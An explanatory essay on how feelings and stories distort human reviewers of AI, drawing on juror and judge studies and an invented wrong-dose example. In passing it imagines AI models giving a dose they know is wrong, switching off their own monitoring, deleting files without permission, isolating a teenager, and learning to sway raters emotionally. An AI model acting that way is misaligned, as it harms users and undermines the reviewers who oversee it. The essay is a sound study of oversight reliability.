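# Emotional and narrative influence on human reviewers of AI

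## What reviewers of AI do and how feelings enter their verdicts

A reviewer of AI is anyone whose verdict on an AI system, or on something it has produced, helps to train, test, release, restrict or stop that system. Reviewers range from contractors who compare chatbot answers all day to executives or officials who make one large decision a year. Every verdict has a criterion, the property the reviewer has to judge, such as factual accuracy or harmfulness. Reviewers may also find an answer touching or an incident report frightening, whether or not that bears on the criterion. Psychologists have studied for decades how such feelings affect judgement, mostly in students, jurors and consumers.

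### Four review jobs

| Job | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer decides | What the verdict affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs for training | A prompt and one or more answers, item after item | Which answer is better, or what score it earns | The training data, and through it the model's later behaviour |
| Red-teaming | A live model that the reviewer is trying to provoke | What to try next, and whether a reply counts as a failure | The list of known faults that developers try to fix |
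| Judging test transcripts | A finished record of a model at work, sometimes very long | Whether the model broke a rule, and how badly | Failure rates and safety reports |
| Deciding on release or shutdown | Summaries, test results, incident reports, colleagues' arguments | Whether the model goes out, stays in or goes off | Everyone who uses the model or would have used it |

Raters, who score or compare outputs to produce training data, usually review the most items and spend the least time on each. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. They write half of the conversation, so any upsetting material is partly their own work, and a scene can build over dozens of turns. People who judge transcripts read the conversation after it has ended and have to work out what the model did, and often why. Members of a release panel are furthest from the raw text because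 they read what other people have selected and worded for them. Feelings can therefore affect the verdict twice, first when a colleague picks an example for a slide and again when the panel reads it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, can spread raters' mistakes to many of a chatbot's answers. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer, producing a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels until it can predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters don't see most of what the chatbot writes during this last stage. One rater's occasional lapses will mostly average out, but if many raters slightly favor touching stories, the reward model can learn that preference as a general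 rule. The chatbot may then learn to tell touching stories even to users who ask practical questions.

### One wrong dose, told twice

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot how many 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day. The usual limit is eight. In the plain version, the chatbot answers that twelve is fine if the user spaces them out. In the story version, it gives the same answer in the same words, then adds a few sentences about a grieving daughter who nursed her father through his last illness. She kept him to eight tablets a day because she was afraid to give him more, and she cannot forgive herself for the nights he lay awake.

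A reviewer judging factual accuracy should fail both answers. The daughter's story contains no evidence about what dose is safe, so the answers are a matched pair, two versions of an item that are equal on the criterion and differ only in emotional or narrative content. If the reviewer fails the plain version and passes the other, that is an emotional shift, a change in the verdict that comes from content with no bearing on the criterion.

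Four terms describe what the added sentences might do. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a feeling, conscious or not, that marks a thing as good or bad. Here the term also covers moods and specific emotions such as fear or disgust. The story version might give a reviewer a lump in the throat. The plain version can arouse affect too, such as a faint dislike of its curt tone.

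Vividness is how concrete, sensory and emotionally striking a text is, apart from the information it carries. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that varied how a risk was presented but kept the information the same. Experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were asked whether they would discharge a mental patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients commit an act of violence, 41% would have refused, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients have a 20% chance of committing one. Follow-up studies suggested that this was because the head count made people imagine "some guy going crazy and killing someone", while the percentage made them imagine one person who would probably hurt nobody.

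Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling focused on its events. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) gives three key elements of a story: characters, events in time, and links of cause and effect. Sympathy is concern for someone that inclines the reviewer to favour them. Here the reviewer feels sympathy for the daughter and may therefore favour the answer that treats her kindly. A reviewer can also feel sympathy for an AI system, such as a chatbot that apologises and pleads for a second chance.

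Small edits can separate the four. If the story is replaced with "twelve tablets will settle over the pain like a warm blanket", the text is still vivid, but it no longer has the daughter or a narrative to absorb the reader. Replacing it with "a bereaved woman asked us to pass this on" gives the reader someone to feel sorry for, in a sentence too short and flat to absorb anybody. Affect may be present in every version.

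### The affect heuristic

These feelings and stories can affect a reviewer's verdict in five ways, several of which may act at once. The experiments on these effects tested students, members of jury pools and people in a few professions, but no reviewers of AI, so the claims below about the tablets are inferences.

People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who dislike it tend to do the reverse. Slovic and colleagues point out that actual risk and benefit tend to rise together, if they are related at all, because societies ban what is both risky and useless. They attribute the opposite pattern in people's judgements to the affect heuristic, a short cut in which a person judges both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about the technology, which takes less work than weighing pros and cons. Melissa Finucane and co-workers tested this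 by giving people information about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. People who read that the benefit was high also lowered their estimate of the risk. In a second study, time pressure made the link between the two judgements much stronger.

Expertise doesn't reliably keep feelings out of risk judgments. Members of the British Toxicological Society gave quick good-or-bad ratings of 30 chemical items, then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would start to worry. The risk at such doses should look uniformly low, but for 95 of 97 toxicologists, the worse a chemical felt, the riskier the exposure seemed, with a median correlation of −0.50.

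A reviewer who judges this way misses danger in an answer they like. A form with separate boxes for helpfulness and safety may not help, because the reviewer can fill in both from one feeling. The reviewer is also likely to give too little weight to the number twelve. Christopher Hsee asked people to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one like new with 10,000 entries and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, the undamaged dictionary drew higher offers, since few of us know offhand whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Similarly, a rater without the dose limit to hand feels nothing in particular about twelve tablets but responds at once to the warmth of the daughter's story.

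Schwarz (2010) raises a fair objection to this body of work in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*. The feeling a thing arouses always comes with the features that arouse it, so researchers often cannot tell which of the two influenced the judgement. A rater who scores the story version higher may be responding to its warmth or may believe that an answer with an example is better, and the preference label would be the same either way.

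### Mood read as information

Reviewers also bring feelings that have nothing to do with the item. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, had 61 undergraduates describe a recent happy or sad event and then rate how satisfied they were with their lives. The experimenters suggested to some of them that the room they sat in could make people feel elated or depressed. Sad students rated their lives lower, unless they could attribute their mood to the room. The suggestion made no difference for happy students. On Schwarz's reading, people ask themselves "how do I feel about this?" and treat the answer as evidence, but stop doing so once they notice that the feeling has another source. However, people sense their feelings more readily than they sense where the feelings come from.

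A second experiment in the same paper, with 84 people interviewed on sunny or rainy days, became famous but has not held up well. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reports an effect of basically zero in 90,000 Australian survey responses, and none in a study of a million Americans. Simonsohn adds that the original gap between sunny and rainy days, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was larger than the gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of mood effects. Simonsohn does not think this refutes the theory, and Schwarz told him that the big surveys had not measured mood. Schwarz also describes a more direct test of the mechanism, in which a frightening message failed to change people's attitudes when they attributed their fear to the side effects of a pill.

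This reviewer doesn't recognize where the feeling came from, so it can distort the rating of an unrelated item. A rater who has just read about the daughter may still be in a low mood during the next task and mark down a sound answer about mortgage rates. Anyone who audits only the emotional items will not find this error.

It is hard to predict how a mood will distort a reviewer's verdict. Schwarz reviews evidence that sad people attend more to detail and happy people rely more on habit and general impressions, so a gloomy rater may be harsher but also more likely to notice the twelve tablets. Reviewers who try to correct for a mood can overcorrect when they have little other information to judge by. Mood tends to have less influence on people who know the subject well, and more on people under time pressure.

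### Motivated reasoning and its limits

Many people in a release meeting care whether the model ships, whereas few raters care what the right number of tablets is. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that would support it, and adopt it only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that their search was one-sided. In one of her studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious.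 Men showed no such difference. In a related study, readers who faced an unwelcome result rated the research methods as less sound, yet they could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones.

This limit suggests that feelings are fairly unlikely to make a reviewer excuse a flat error that breaks a written rule. If a guideline gives eight tablets as the maximum, a reviewer who sympathises with the daughter has little excuse to pass an answer that exceeds it. Without the guideline, or if the criterion is "overall helpfulness", the reviewer can easily find respectable reasons to pass the answer, such as that doctors sometimes depart from standard doses or that the user can read the packet. In a release meeting, the same habit leads people to complain of a small sample in a test that would delay the launch and accept an equally small one in a test that would allow it, without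 noticing the double standard. Each complaint may be correct by itself.

In the studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several biases, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Expecting to justify a judgement did not reduce biases where people had no better method available, and in one case it made the judgement worse. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still list it as an open question how to tell whether a given bias comes from a wish or from some other process. They lean towards the view that relevance to a person's self-image best predicts motivated reasoning, but they want more research on this. If they are right, an engineer who thinks of the model as their own work is at more risk than a contractor who had not heard of it before the review.

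### Absorption and the missing objection

A reader absorbed in a story may never think of an objection that a motivated reviewer would notice and explain away. Green and Brock (2000) argue in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* that absorbed readers temporarily lose access to some of their real-world knowledge. Their argument builds on earlier work holding that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes effort, which absorbed readers are reluctant to interrupt the story to make.

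To test this, the experimenters gave 69 students a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Afterwards the students went back over the text and circled any "false notes", places that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed students circled fewer. This correlation could run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes is unlikely to stay absorbed. The experimenters had tried to vary absorption through their instructions, but average absorption scores moved only from 65 to 74 on a scale from 15 to 105, which was not statistically significant. In a later experiment with 258 people, the instructions did change absorption, and the less absorbed readers ended up with fewer of the beliefs that the story implied. So the evidence that absorption has a causal effect is stronger for beliefs than for spotting errors.

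In the smaller experiment, some of the students had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. A number of them volunteered that they had tried but got caught up in the story and couldn't do it, which should worry anyone who relies on checklists. A warning that the daughter does not exist might not help much either, because across Green and Brock's experiments it made little difference whether readers believed a story was fact or fiction.

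On this route, the reviewer doesn't notice the wrong dose. Green and Appel cite Krause and Rucker (2020), who found that stories reduce people's processing of arguments, so a story may help a weak argument while a strong one may do better as plain fact. If that holds for chatbot answers, the daughter's story helps an answer that says twelve tablets more than it would help one that says eight. The rater then becomes worse at telling the two apart, which is a more serious fault than general leniency. Absorption has limits, though, because attention rises and falls during a story and people who find a story corny get less absorbed in it. A rater who has read many stories about grieving daughters in one day may stop being moved by them, or may get annoyed.

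### Building the most coherent story

Reviewers sometimes construct the story themselves. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, worked with people from jury pools and proposed that jurors first turn the evidence into a story of what happened, then choose the verdict category that the story fits best. The Jury Expert's *Jury Decision-Making in Excuse Defense Cases* (2015) lists four standards by which jurors evaluate such a story: coverage (how much of the evidence it accounts for), coherence (whether it makes sense as a whole), uniqueness (whether a rival story would do as well), and goodness of fit (how closely it matches the legal category). None of this requires emotion, so even a calm reader can go wrong. In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie made the story easier or harder to construct, and verdicts changed even though people remembered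 the evidence equally well in every condition.

Transcript review seems to be the job most open to this influence, because the reviewer has to turn a long record of a model's work into an account of what the model was doing. Suppose the log behind the tablet answer shows that the chatbot looked up the limit, found eight and wrote twelve anyway. A reviewer who has decided that a kind assistant made a slip may overlook that line or put it down to a glitch. Another, who has decided that the machine is deceitful, may overlook a garbled search result two lines earlier that would explain the wrong answer. Both miss evidence that doesn't fit their story, and both may later "remember" a motive that they supplied themselves.

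A reviewer who is given a ready-made story may have less of this work to do. Green and Appel report a study in which readers judged claims as more truthful when they drove the plot than when they were incidental to it. The difference lasted two weeks and did not depend on how absorbed the readers had been. The tablets drive the plot of the daughter's story, since her father lay awake because she gave him too few.

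The timing of judgements also seems to matter. In the later jury experiments, people who gave one overall judgement at the end of the case followed the story model, while judgements made after each block of evidence looked more like a running tally. A reviewer who marks a transcript step by step may therefore be less exposed to narrative influence than one who decides after reading it all.

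## Deciding when an emotional response is an error

A feeling that changes a verdict isn't always a mistake. For example, a reviewer might feel alarmed by a chatbot's advice on paracetamol, check the packet and rightly fail the answer. A review manager can separate such cases from errors with an invariance test, which requires that two items equal on the criterion get the same verdict, whatever else differs.

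### The invariance test

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, apply the legal form of this principle to judges, who ought to treat litigants alike if the litigants are alike in every relevant respect. For a matched pair of AI outputs, the manager can put a number on any departure from it:

emotional shift = (average verdict on the emotional version) − (average verdict on the plain version)

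If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the averages are pass rates. Suppose 100 reviewers judge the plain answer that allows twelve tablets, and another 100 judge the version with the grieving daughter. If 10 pass the plain answer and 25 pass the one with the daughter, the shift is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, or fifteen extra wrong verdicts per hundred reviewers. The manager needs an average because one person may judge the same item differently on different days, and nobody can read the second version fresh after reading the first.

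The shift measures only one kind of error. The 10 reviewers who passed the plain answer were also wrong, for reasons unrelated to the daughter. A panel that passes both versions every time has a shift of zero but catches no wrong answers. A story can also push people towards the right verdict. If the chatbot had correctly said eight tablets and the story had raised the pass rate from 80% to 95%, the extra reviewers would be right for a bad reason, and the same habit would lead them to pass the next wrong answer. Upward and downward shifts can also cancel out over many pairs, so an average near zero may hide large shifts on particular items.

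Most of the effort goes into making the two versions equal in everything relevant to the decision. In one of Wistrich and colleagues' invented cases, judges had to decide whether a borrower could escape a credit card debt, which depended on whether she had known that she couldn't repay it. In one version she had spent the money on a spring-break trip, and in the other on visiting her very ill mother. In *Why Choose?*, a reply to the study, Maroney, a law professor who studies judges' emotions, points out that the second borrower's sense of responsibility might bear on what she knew, as the researchers concede. The tablet pair would have the same flaw if the daughter's father had taken twelve a day for months without harm. His experience would be weak evidence about a safe dose, but still evidence, so a reviewer who gave it a little weight would not be making the error that the manager is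 looking for.

The manager also has to choose the criterion before writing the two versions. If raters are judging overall helpfulness instead of factual accuracy, some of the story's warmth may legitimately count toward the rating, and the two versions are no longer equal.

### When a shift is a vulnerability

A shift becomes a vulnerability, a weakness that can be exploited, if four things are true:

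1. Feelings move reviewers' verdicts.
2. The movement is unrelated to the criterion.
3. Someone, or some training process, can supply the feeling.
4. The verdict has consequences.

The evidence that emotional material changes verdicts is stronger than the evidence that feelings cause the change. Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025), in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, cite a meta-analysis in which guilty verdicts were slightly more common after gruesome photographs than after neutral ones. They found nine studies, most of them small, that tested whether emotion explained the difference. Disgust seemed to explain part of it. Fear and general good or bad feeling did not, and neither did anger or sadness in most of the studies that measured them. Wistrich and colleagues found that judges ruled more favourably for sympathetic litigants, but they did not measure the judges' sympathy, and some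 of the litigants they compared also differed in age or gender. A manager can measure a shift in reviewers' decisions without knowing its cause, but needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. For example, asking reviewers to stay calm will do little if a photograph sways them because they treat it as better proof than a written description.

Part of a lawyer's job in court is to evoke feelings. Wistrich and colleagues advise lawyers to pick likeable clients when they have the choice, and to assemble the facts into a story that shows the client in a favourable light. An engineer who picks the examples for a release meeting has similar power. RLHF could also train models to evoke feelings without anybody intending it, to the extent that raters' preference labels favour touching answers. A rater's low mood after a bad night may cause many errors too, but a model or a colleague can't easily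 steer them, so they call for rest breaks and second opinions more than for defences against manipulation.

An emotional response can affect later cases when the decision it influenced sets a precedent. Wistrich and colleagues imagine two plaintiffs, one likeable and one not, who bring the same close question about a statute. If the likeable plaintiff's case comes first, the court may read the statute broadly, and a later plaintiff of average appeal wins. If the other case comes first, the court may read it narrowly, and then even a likeable plaintiff can lose later. A review team runs the same risk when its ruling on an early borderline item becomes the worked example in the rating guideline. Every later rater then applies a rule partly shaped by one touching answer, even if that rater feels nothing. The emotional influence matters little, however, if a later check, such as an automatic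 comparison with published dose limits, would catch the error.

The remaining claim, that the change in the verdict is unrelated to the criterion, is the hardest of the four to establish because an experiment can show that a feeling changed a verdict, but someone still has to decide what the criterion covers.

### Disgust, fear and remorse

*Emotion, Proof and Prejudice* (Bandes and Salerno, 2014) argues that the same emotion can help people answer one question and distort their answer to another. Outrage at crime scene photographs may help a jury in a death penalty case judge how heinous a murder was, but it is irrelevant to whether the defendant committed it.

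Disgust is hard to classify as an error when reviewers are judging harmfulness, because some outputs are disgusting because they are harmful. A reviewer who recoils from a reply that humiliates a vulnerable user has noticed something relevant. The same reviewer may recoil from an accurate description of an infected wound, written for a nurse, and feel nothing about a recipe for a poison. Bandes and Salerno note that the legal scholars Martha Nussbaum and Dan Kahan disagree about whether disgust is a useful moral guide. A manager can test reviewers without settling that debate by using two sets of paired outputs, one in which the outputs in each pair are equally harmful but differ in how disgusting they are, and one in which they are equally disgusting but differ in harm. Reviewers should give both outputs in a pair the same verdict in the first set and different verdicts in the second. If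 they do the reverse, they are judging disgust instead of harm.

Fear of a snake alerts a person to danger, and fear of a model that has switched off its own monitoring may do the same for a release panel. The fear is fitting if it rises and falls with the danger. It causes an emotional shift if the panel's verdict changes when someone rewrites the incident report in more frightening words without changing the facts.

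If two versions with the same facts get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Readers told that "20 out of every 100" patients become violent may overestimate the danger, or readers told "20%" may underestimate it. Because the verdict on the plain version may be the wrong one, a manager should check both against an outside standard, such as the known failure rate, before treating the flat wording as neutral.

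A fitting emotion can also affect judgments about other questions. Bandes and Salerno warn that angry jurors may look for evidence that justifies their anger, dismiss the rest and become overconfident. This is less certain because van Doorn and colleagues found that most studies gave anger no clear role in guilty verdicts. The possibility is still a reason for a panel to settle what the model did before discussing how bad it was.

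A judge may consider remorse when choosing a sentence, but not when interpreting a statute. In another of Wistrich and colleagues' cases, judges had to decide whether a man who pasted a false US visa into a genuine Peruvian passport had forged an identification card. The answer can't depend on whether he came to earn money for his critically ill daughter or to hunt down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel.

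Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission and then apologises at length. The apology doesn't affect whether the model broke the rule, but it is part of the evidence when a reviewer is judging how well the model handled its mistake. Whether the model deserves sympathy is a separate question. When a team is deciding on future restrictions, the apology matters only as far as such apologies predict better behaviour, which the team can check in the model's record.

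### The case for trusting emotion

Maroney objects that Wistrich and colleagues offer "a false choice" between following the law and following feelings. On this view, their experiments test only the affect heuristic, a quick sense of liking or disliking, and provide little evidence about emotion in general. Anger or compassion usually includes a judgement that the person can put into words, and that judgement may or may not be accurate and fair.

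Maroney's example is a judge sentencing a drug addict for fraud. The man sincerely wants to recover, and his children will go into low-quality foster care if he goes to prison. His victim, an elderly widow, has lost her home. A conscientious judge will feel several emotions at once, each with reasons behind it, and needs to think carefully to reach a decision that respects them all. Maroney calls this "feeling slow", by analogy with "thinking slow".

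Under this reply, the invariance test still applies to narrow questions. Maroney accepts that the best of the experiments varied something with no clearly permissible bearing on the ruling, and that judges should watch for the resulting bias. The disagreement is about how many questions are that narrow. Whether twelve tablets is a safe dose is certainly a narrow question. The decision to switch off a companion chatbot that lonely people depend on is broader, because a panel that refused to consider their distress would be leaving out part of the harm. Wistrich and colleagues don't insist that judges always set emotion aside either, and they allow that where the law is unclear, it may be sensible for rulings to follow the community's sense of fairness.

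Bandes and Salerno also cite evidence from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose brain-damaged patients had lost their emotions but kept their other mental faculties. These patients made decisions that harmed themselves or others, or could not decide at all. So people seem to need emotion to decide well, though that doesn't make any particular feeling good evidence about an AI output.

A more practical defence is that emotion can detect faults that a checklist omits. A reviewer may pass a chatbot's reply to a teenager on every checklist item, still feel uneasy, and see on rereading that the chatbot has been nudging the teenager to stop confiding in anyone else. The error here is in the checklist, so the manager can ask the reviewer to name the feature behind the unease, decide whether it belongs in the criterion, and build a matched pair to test whether other reviewers respond to it.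 Some sound warnings are hard to put into words, though, and a rule that ignored them all would miss real faults. Recording the unease and sending the item to a second reviewer before settling the verdict seems a reasonable compromise.

### Weighing value against prejudice under Rule 403

In US federal courts, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value (how much it helps to prove a point). The drafters' notes, which Justia's *Rule 403* (2013) reproduces, define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly but not always an emotional one. A judge can therefore still admit evidence that upsets jurors.

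The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) explains how to do this weighing. Prosecutors had charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with several crimes, including possessing a gun after a felony conviction. His earlier crime was an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to admit to having a qualifying conviction so that jurors would not hear what it was for, but the trial judge let prosecutors show them the record.

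The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was an error. A judge who sees a risk of unfair prejudice should also consider whether other available evidence proves the same point with less risk. If it does, the judge should discount the value of the original evidence and weigh what remains against the risk. Old Chief's admission proved everything the charge required about his past. The record added almost nothing except the risk that jurors would convict him for being violent.

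In the same opinion, the Court strongly defended vivid evidence. It wrote that "a syllogism is not a story," and that jurors who hear bare admissions instead of an account of events may wonder what the court is hiding from them. Prosecutors can therefore usually refuse offers like Old Chief's, and the Court limited its holding to proof of a defendant's felony status.

A review team could likewise compare emotional material with its substitutes. Suppose a release panel needs to know how often a model gives wrong doses. A table showing 12 failures in 500 tests gives the rate, and a transcript in which a user describes a dying father adds nothing to it. If the panel has to decide how serious the failures are, the transcript may show something the table can't, such as how convincing the advice would sound to a frightened person. Whoever prepares the meeting can use three questions that Bandes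 and Salerno propose for courts: what information the item is meant to convey, how emotion affects the way it comes across, and whether that helps or hinders the purpose of the proceeding. That person should not vote, because they will have seen the excluded material, which a judge would keep from jurors.

Telling reviewers to ignore the upsetting parts is a weaker safeguard. Rule 403's drafters ask judges to consider whether such an instruction is likely to work. In Old Chief's trial, the instruction was muddled. The judge told jurors not to treat his earlier conviction as evidence of guilt, although one of the charges required them to find that he had been convicted. If they had followed the instruction literally, they would have acquitted him on that charge for the wrong reason.

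A review team should not copy the word "substantially", because it tilts the balance towards letting evidence in. Lewis (1989), in *Proof and Prejudice*, argues that this raises the risk of convicting innocent people. Bandes and Salerno describe two stricter standards. The federal death penalty statute excludes evidence if unfair prejudice outweighs its value even slightly, and Utah's courts, at the time Bandes and Salerno wrote, made the side offering a gruesome photograph show why the jury needed it. Utah's approach suits a release panel better, because a panel can ask for a missing transcript the next day, while a jury has to decide on what it was given. The panel should still get a plain note of every incident whose details were left out, or the screening could hide a real danger.

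## Estimating the effect from jurors and judges

Rule 403 is based on the assumption that upsetting evidence can sway a verdict, and a review manager needs to know by how much. Studies of judges and jurors are a good source of estimates because both groups apply a stated criterion and researchers have tested them with pairs of nearly identical cases. None of the participants were reviewing AI.

### Six invented cases

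Wistrich and colleagues tested about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada at 18 training events between 2008 and 2013. Before a talk with a deliberately vague title, the judges filled in an anonymous questionnaire with a few short invented cases. Each judge saw only one randomly chosen version of a case, so nobody could compare two versions and guess what the researchers were studying.

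| Case and number of judges | What the judges had to decide | Less sympathetic version | More sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa (508) | Whether pasting a false visa into a real passport is forging an identification card | Cartel killer: 60% ruled against him | Father of a sick child: 44% ruled against him |
| Medical marijuana (138) | Whether a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest is a valid defence | 19-year-old on probation: 54% dismissed the charges | 55-year-old with bone cancer: 84% dismissed them |
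| Strip search (231) | Whether a jail may strip-search everyone it admits | Armed robber suing alone: 50% ruled for him | Student protester suing alone: 84% ruled for her |
| Credit card debt (201) | Whether to cancel a debt that the borrower may have known they couldn't repay | Spring-break trip: 32% cancelled it | Visit to an ill mother: 52% cancelled it |
| Drug test (366) | Whether prosecutors may use drugs found after a random test of a ferry-terminal janitor | Heroin: 55% allowed it | Marijuana: 44% allowed it |
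| Pollution (391) | How much a polluter should pay as punishment | Out-of-state polluter: median $1.5 million | In-state polluter: median $1 million |

The forged-visa result is the most secure. If the defendant's story made no difference, a gap of 16 percentage points would occur by chance in only about three of 10,000 experiments (p = 0.0003). Federal judges also chose a sentence, and the law lets them consider motive when sentencing, so they could have expressed all their sympathy there. They gave the father less time in prison, but they also interpreted the statute more favorably for him. Of the 39 who judged him, 19 found that he had committed forgery, compared with 36 of the 57 who judged the killer.

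Experience on the bench didn't protect judges from this. New judges were harsher overall, but the gap between the two defendants was 13 points among them and 16 among experienced judges, too similar to count as a difference. The credit card case suggests the same. The 201 judges who decided it were more than half of the country's bankruptcy judges, and they had ruled on such debts hundreds of times. The reason for the trip still moved their rulings by 20 points, though the two borrowers may not have been equal on the legal question.

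Specialist training might help, but the evidence is mixed. In the marijuana case, Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials dismissed the charges at almost the same rate for both defendants, 74% and 76%. Other Canadian judges dismissed them at rates of 65% and 100%. But judges of New York City's criminal court, who also hear criminal cases all day, showed the widest gap, 38% to 81%. Only 36 of the Canadian specialists answered, so their results are quite compatible with a true gap of 20 points.

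In the strip-search case, the researchers also told some judges that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. Support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber barely changed, from 50% to 51%. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges saw the robber as a typical prisoner and the student as an exception, so thinking about other prisoners weakened the student's advantage. This explanation is plausible but not well established (p = 0.07), and the two plaintiffs also differed in sex and age.

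An earlier version of this case had the opposite result. The researchers asked 60 Ohio appeal judges to uphold or overturn a ruling in favour of either the robber or a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. Among those who answered, 63% upheld the robber's win and only 48% upheld the nun's. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the researchers suspected that some judges disliked the politics of the protest. A manager could similarly choose a "sympathetic" character whom the reviewers don't find sympathetic.

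The drug-test result is weaker than it looks in the table. Administrative judges in New York City treated the two janitors alike. The researchers decided that $4,000 worth of heroin might not have seemed bad enough, so for the other three groups they raised it to $15,000 and added a list of contacts at a local high school. Those groups allowed the evidence 42% of the time for marijuana and 56% for heroin (p = 0.04). Strengthening the contrast after a null result was reasonable, but it makes a borderline finding less convincing. (One sentence in the paper gives the heroin figure as the share who excluded the evidence, whereas its table gives it as the share who allowed it.)

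The pollution case tested loyalty to one's own state more than sympathy. The average awards, about $2.15 million and $1.98 million, differed by less than the median awards did, and in Ohio the two medians were identical.

### How far to trust these gaps

Wistrich and colleagues chose conditions likely to produce large gaps. The legal questions were close or the tests vague, the litigants were often near opposite extremes, and judges couldn't choose a compromise such as convicting the man with cancer and suspending his sentence. Other conditions probably made the gaps smaller. The judges read restrained summaries about people they knew to be imaginary, and they saw no photographs or weeping witnesses.

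Wistrich and colleagues think feelings influence how judges use their discretion when the law leaves them some, but the results don't suggest that judges ignore clear law. They expect feelings to have even more influence on decisions about disputed facts, which are often more uncertain than the law. They also expect jurors to be more susceptible than judges. They did not test either prediction.

A gap of 16 points means that at least 16% of judges would have ruled differently on the other version. The share could be higher, because some judges may have shifted in the opposite direction and cancelled out part of the effect. Each judge saw only one version, so the experiment can't show which judges would have changed their ruling.

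### A war-crimes appeal

A short questionnaire may exaggerate the influence of a striking detail, because participants have little else to read. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) used a much more realistic task, giving US federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal with written arguments from both sides, a statement of agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier ruling.

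*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which later repeated the experiment with language models, describes the materials in detail. They came from the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom prosecutors accused of aiding war crimes by supporting a Bosnian Serb army. The appeal turned on whether a person who helps an army is guilty only if the help was "specifically directed" at its crimes. The original researchers replaced Perišić with either an invented Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or an invented Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. They also varied whether the earlier ruling supported upholding or overturning the conviction.

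Thirty-one judges took part, and the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The earlier ruling had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the earlier ruling, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

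The judges may have been sincere. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that judges in their own experiments argued in good faith from statutes and policy without noticing that sympathy had swayed them. They describe an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which people had to decide whether a message on a website was more like a newspaper article, which can be libellous, or a telephone call, which under the rules of the exercise could not. People chose the comparison that helped a likeable litigant or hurt an odious one, then applied the same view to an unrelated case that raised the same question. Sympathy had changed how they understood the rule, so their later reasoning could be consistent and still be influenced by their feelings about the first litigant.

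The main weakness of the war-crimes experiment is its small sample. Thirty-one judges were split among four combinations of defendant and ruling, leaving about eight in each, so a few unusual judges could change any of the percentages substantially. Oddly, the judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured overturning it than when it favoured upholding it. Posner and Saran's figures imply that when the ruling supported conviction, only about 40% of judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction, compared with 100% for the unsympathetic man. They suggest that the small sample may explain the reversal.

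The earlier ruling did not sway the judges, but this is also weaker evidence about the influence of law than it first appears. The ruling was only persuasive authority, so judges could consider it but did not have to follow it. The version that favoured overturning the conviction was especially weak, because that court had mentioned the "specific direction" requirement without discussing it at length or relying on it. Posner and Saran add that a judge might treat remorse as slight evidence of the defendant's intent. That argument seems weak when the remorse came after the war, but it means that the two versions of the defendant may not have been exactly equal on the legal question.

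Spamann and Klöhn later gave the appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools and found the reverse pattern (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The students followed the earlier ruling and did not respond strongly to the defendant's character. They also moved through the documents differently and gave different kinds of reasons. Posner and Saran interpret this to mean that students apply rules more mechanically, while judges are more willing to depart from a rule when it leads to a result they think is wrong. Professional experience may therefore sometimes make people more willing to act on sympathy.

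### Larger samples and smaller effects

The 45-point gap shrank when more judges took part. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) combines the American judges from the first experiment with judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India, for a total of 299. Judges upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic man's (p = 0.06). If the gap among the Americans was about 45 points, the gap in the other six countries must have been only about five.

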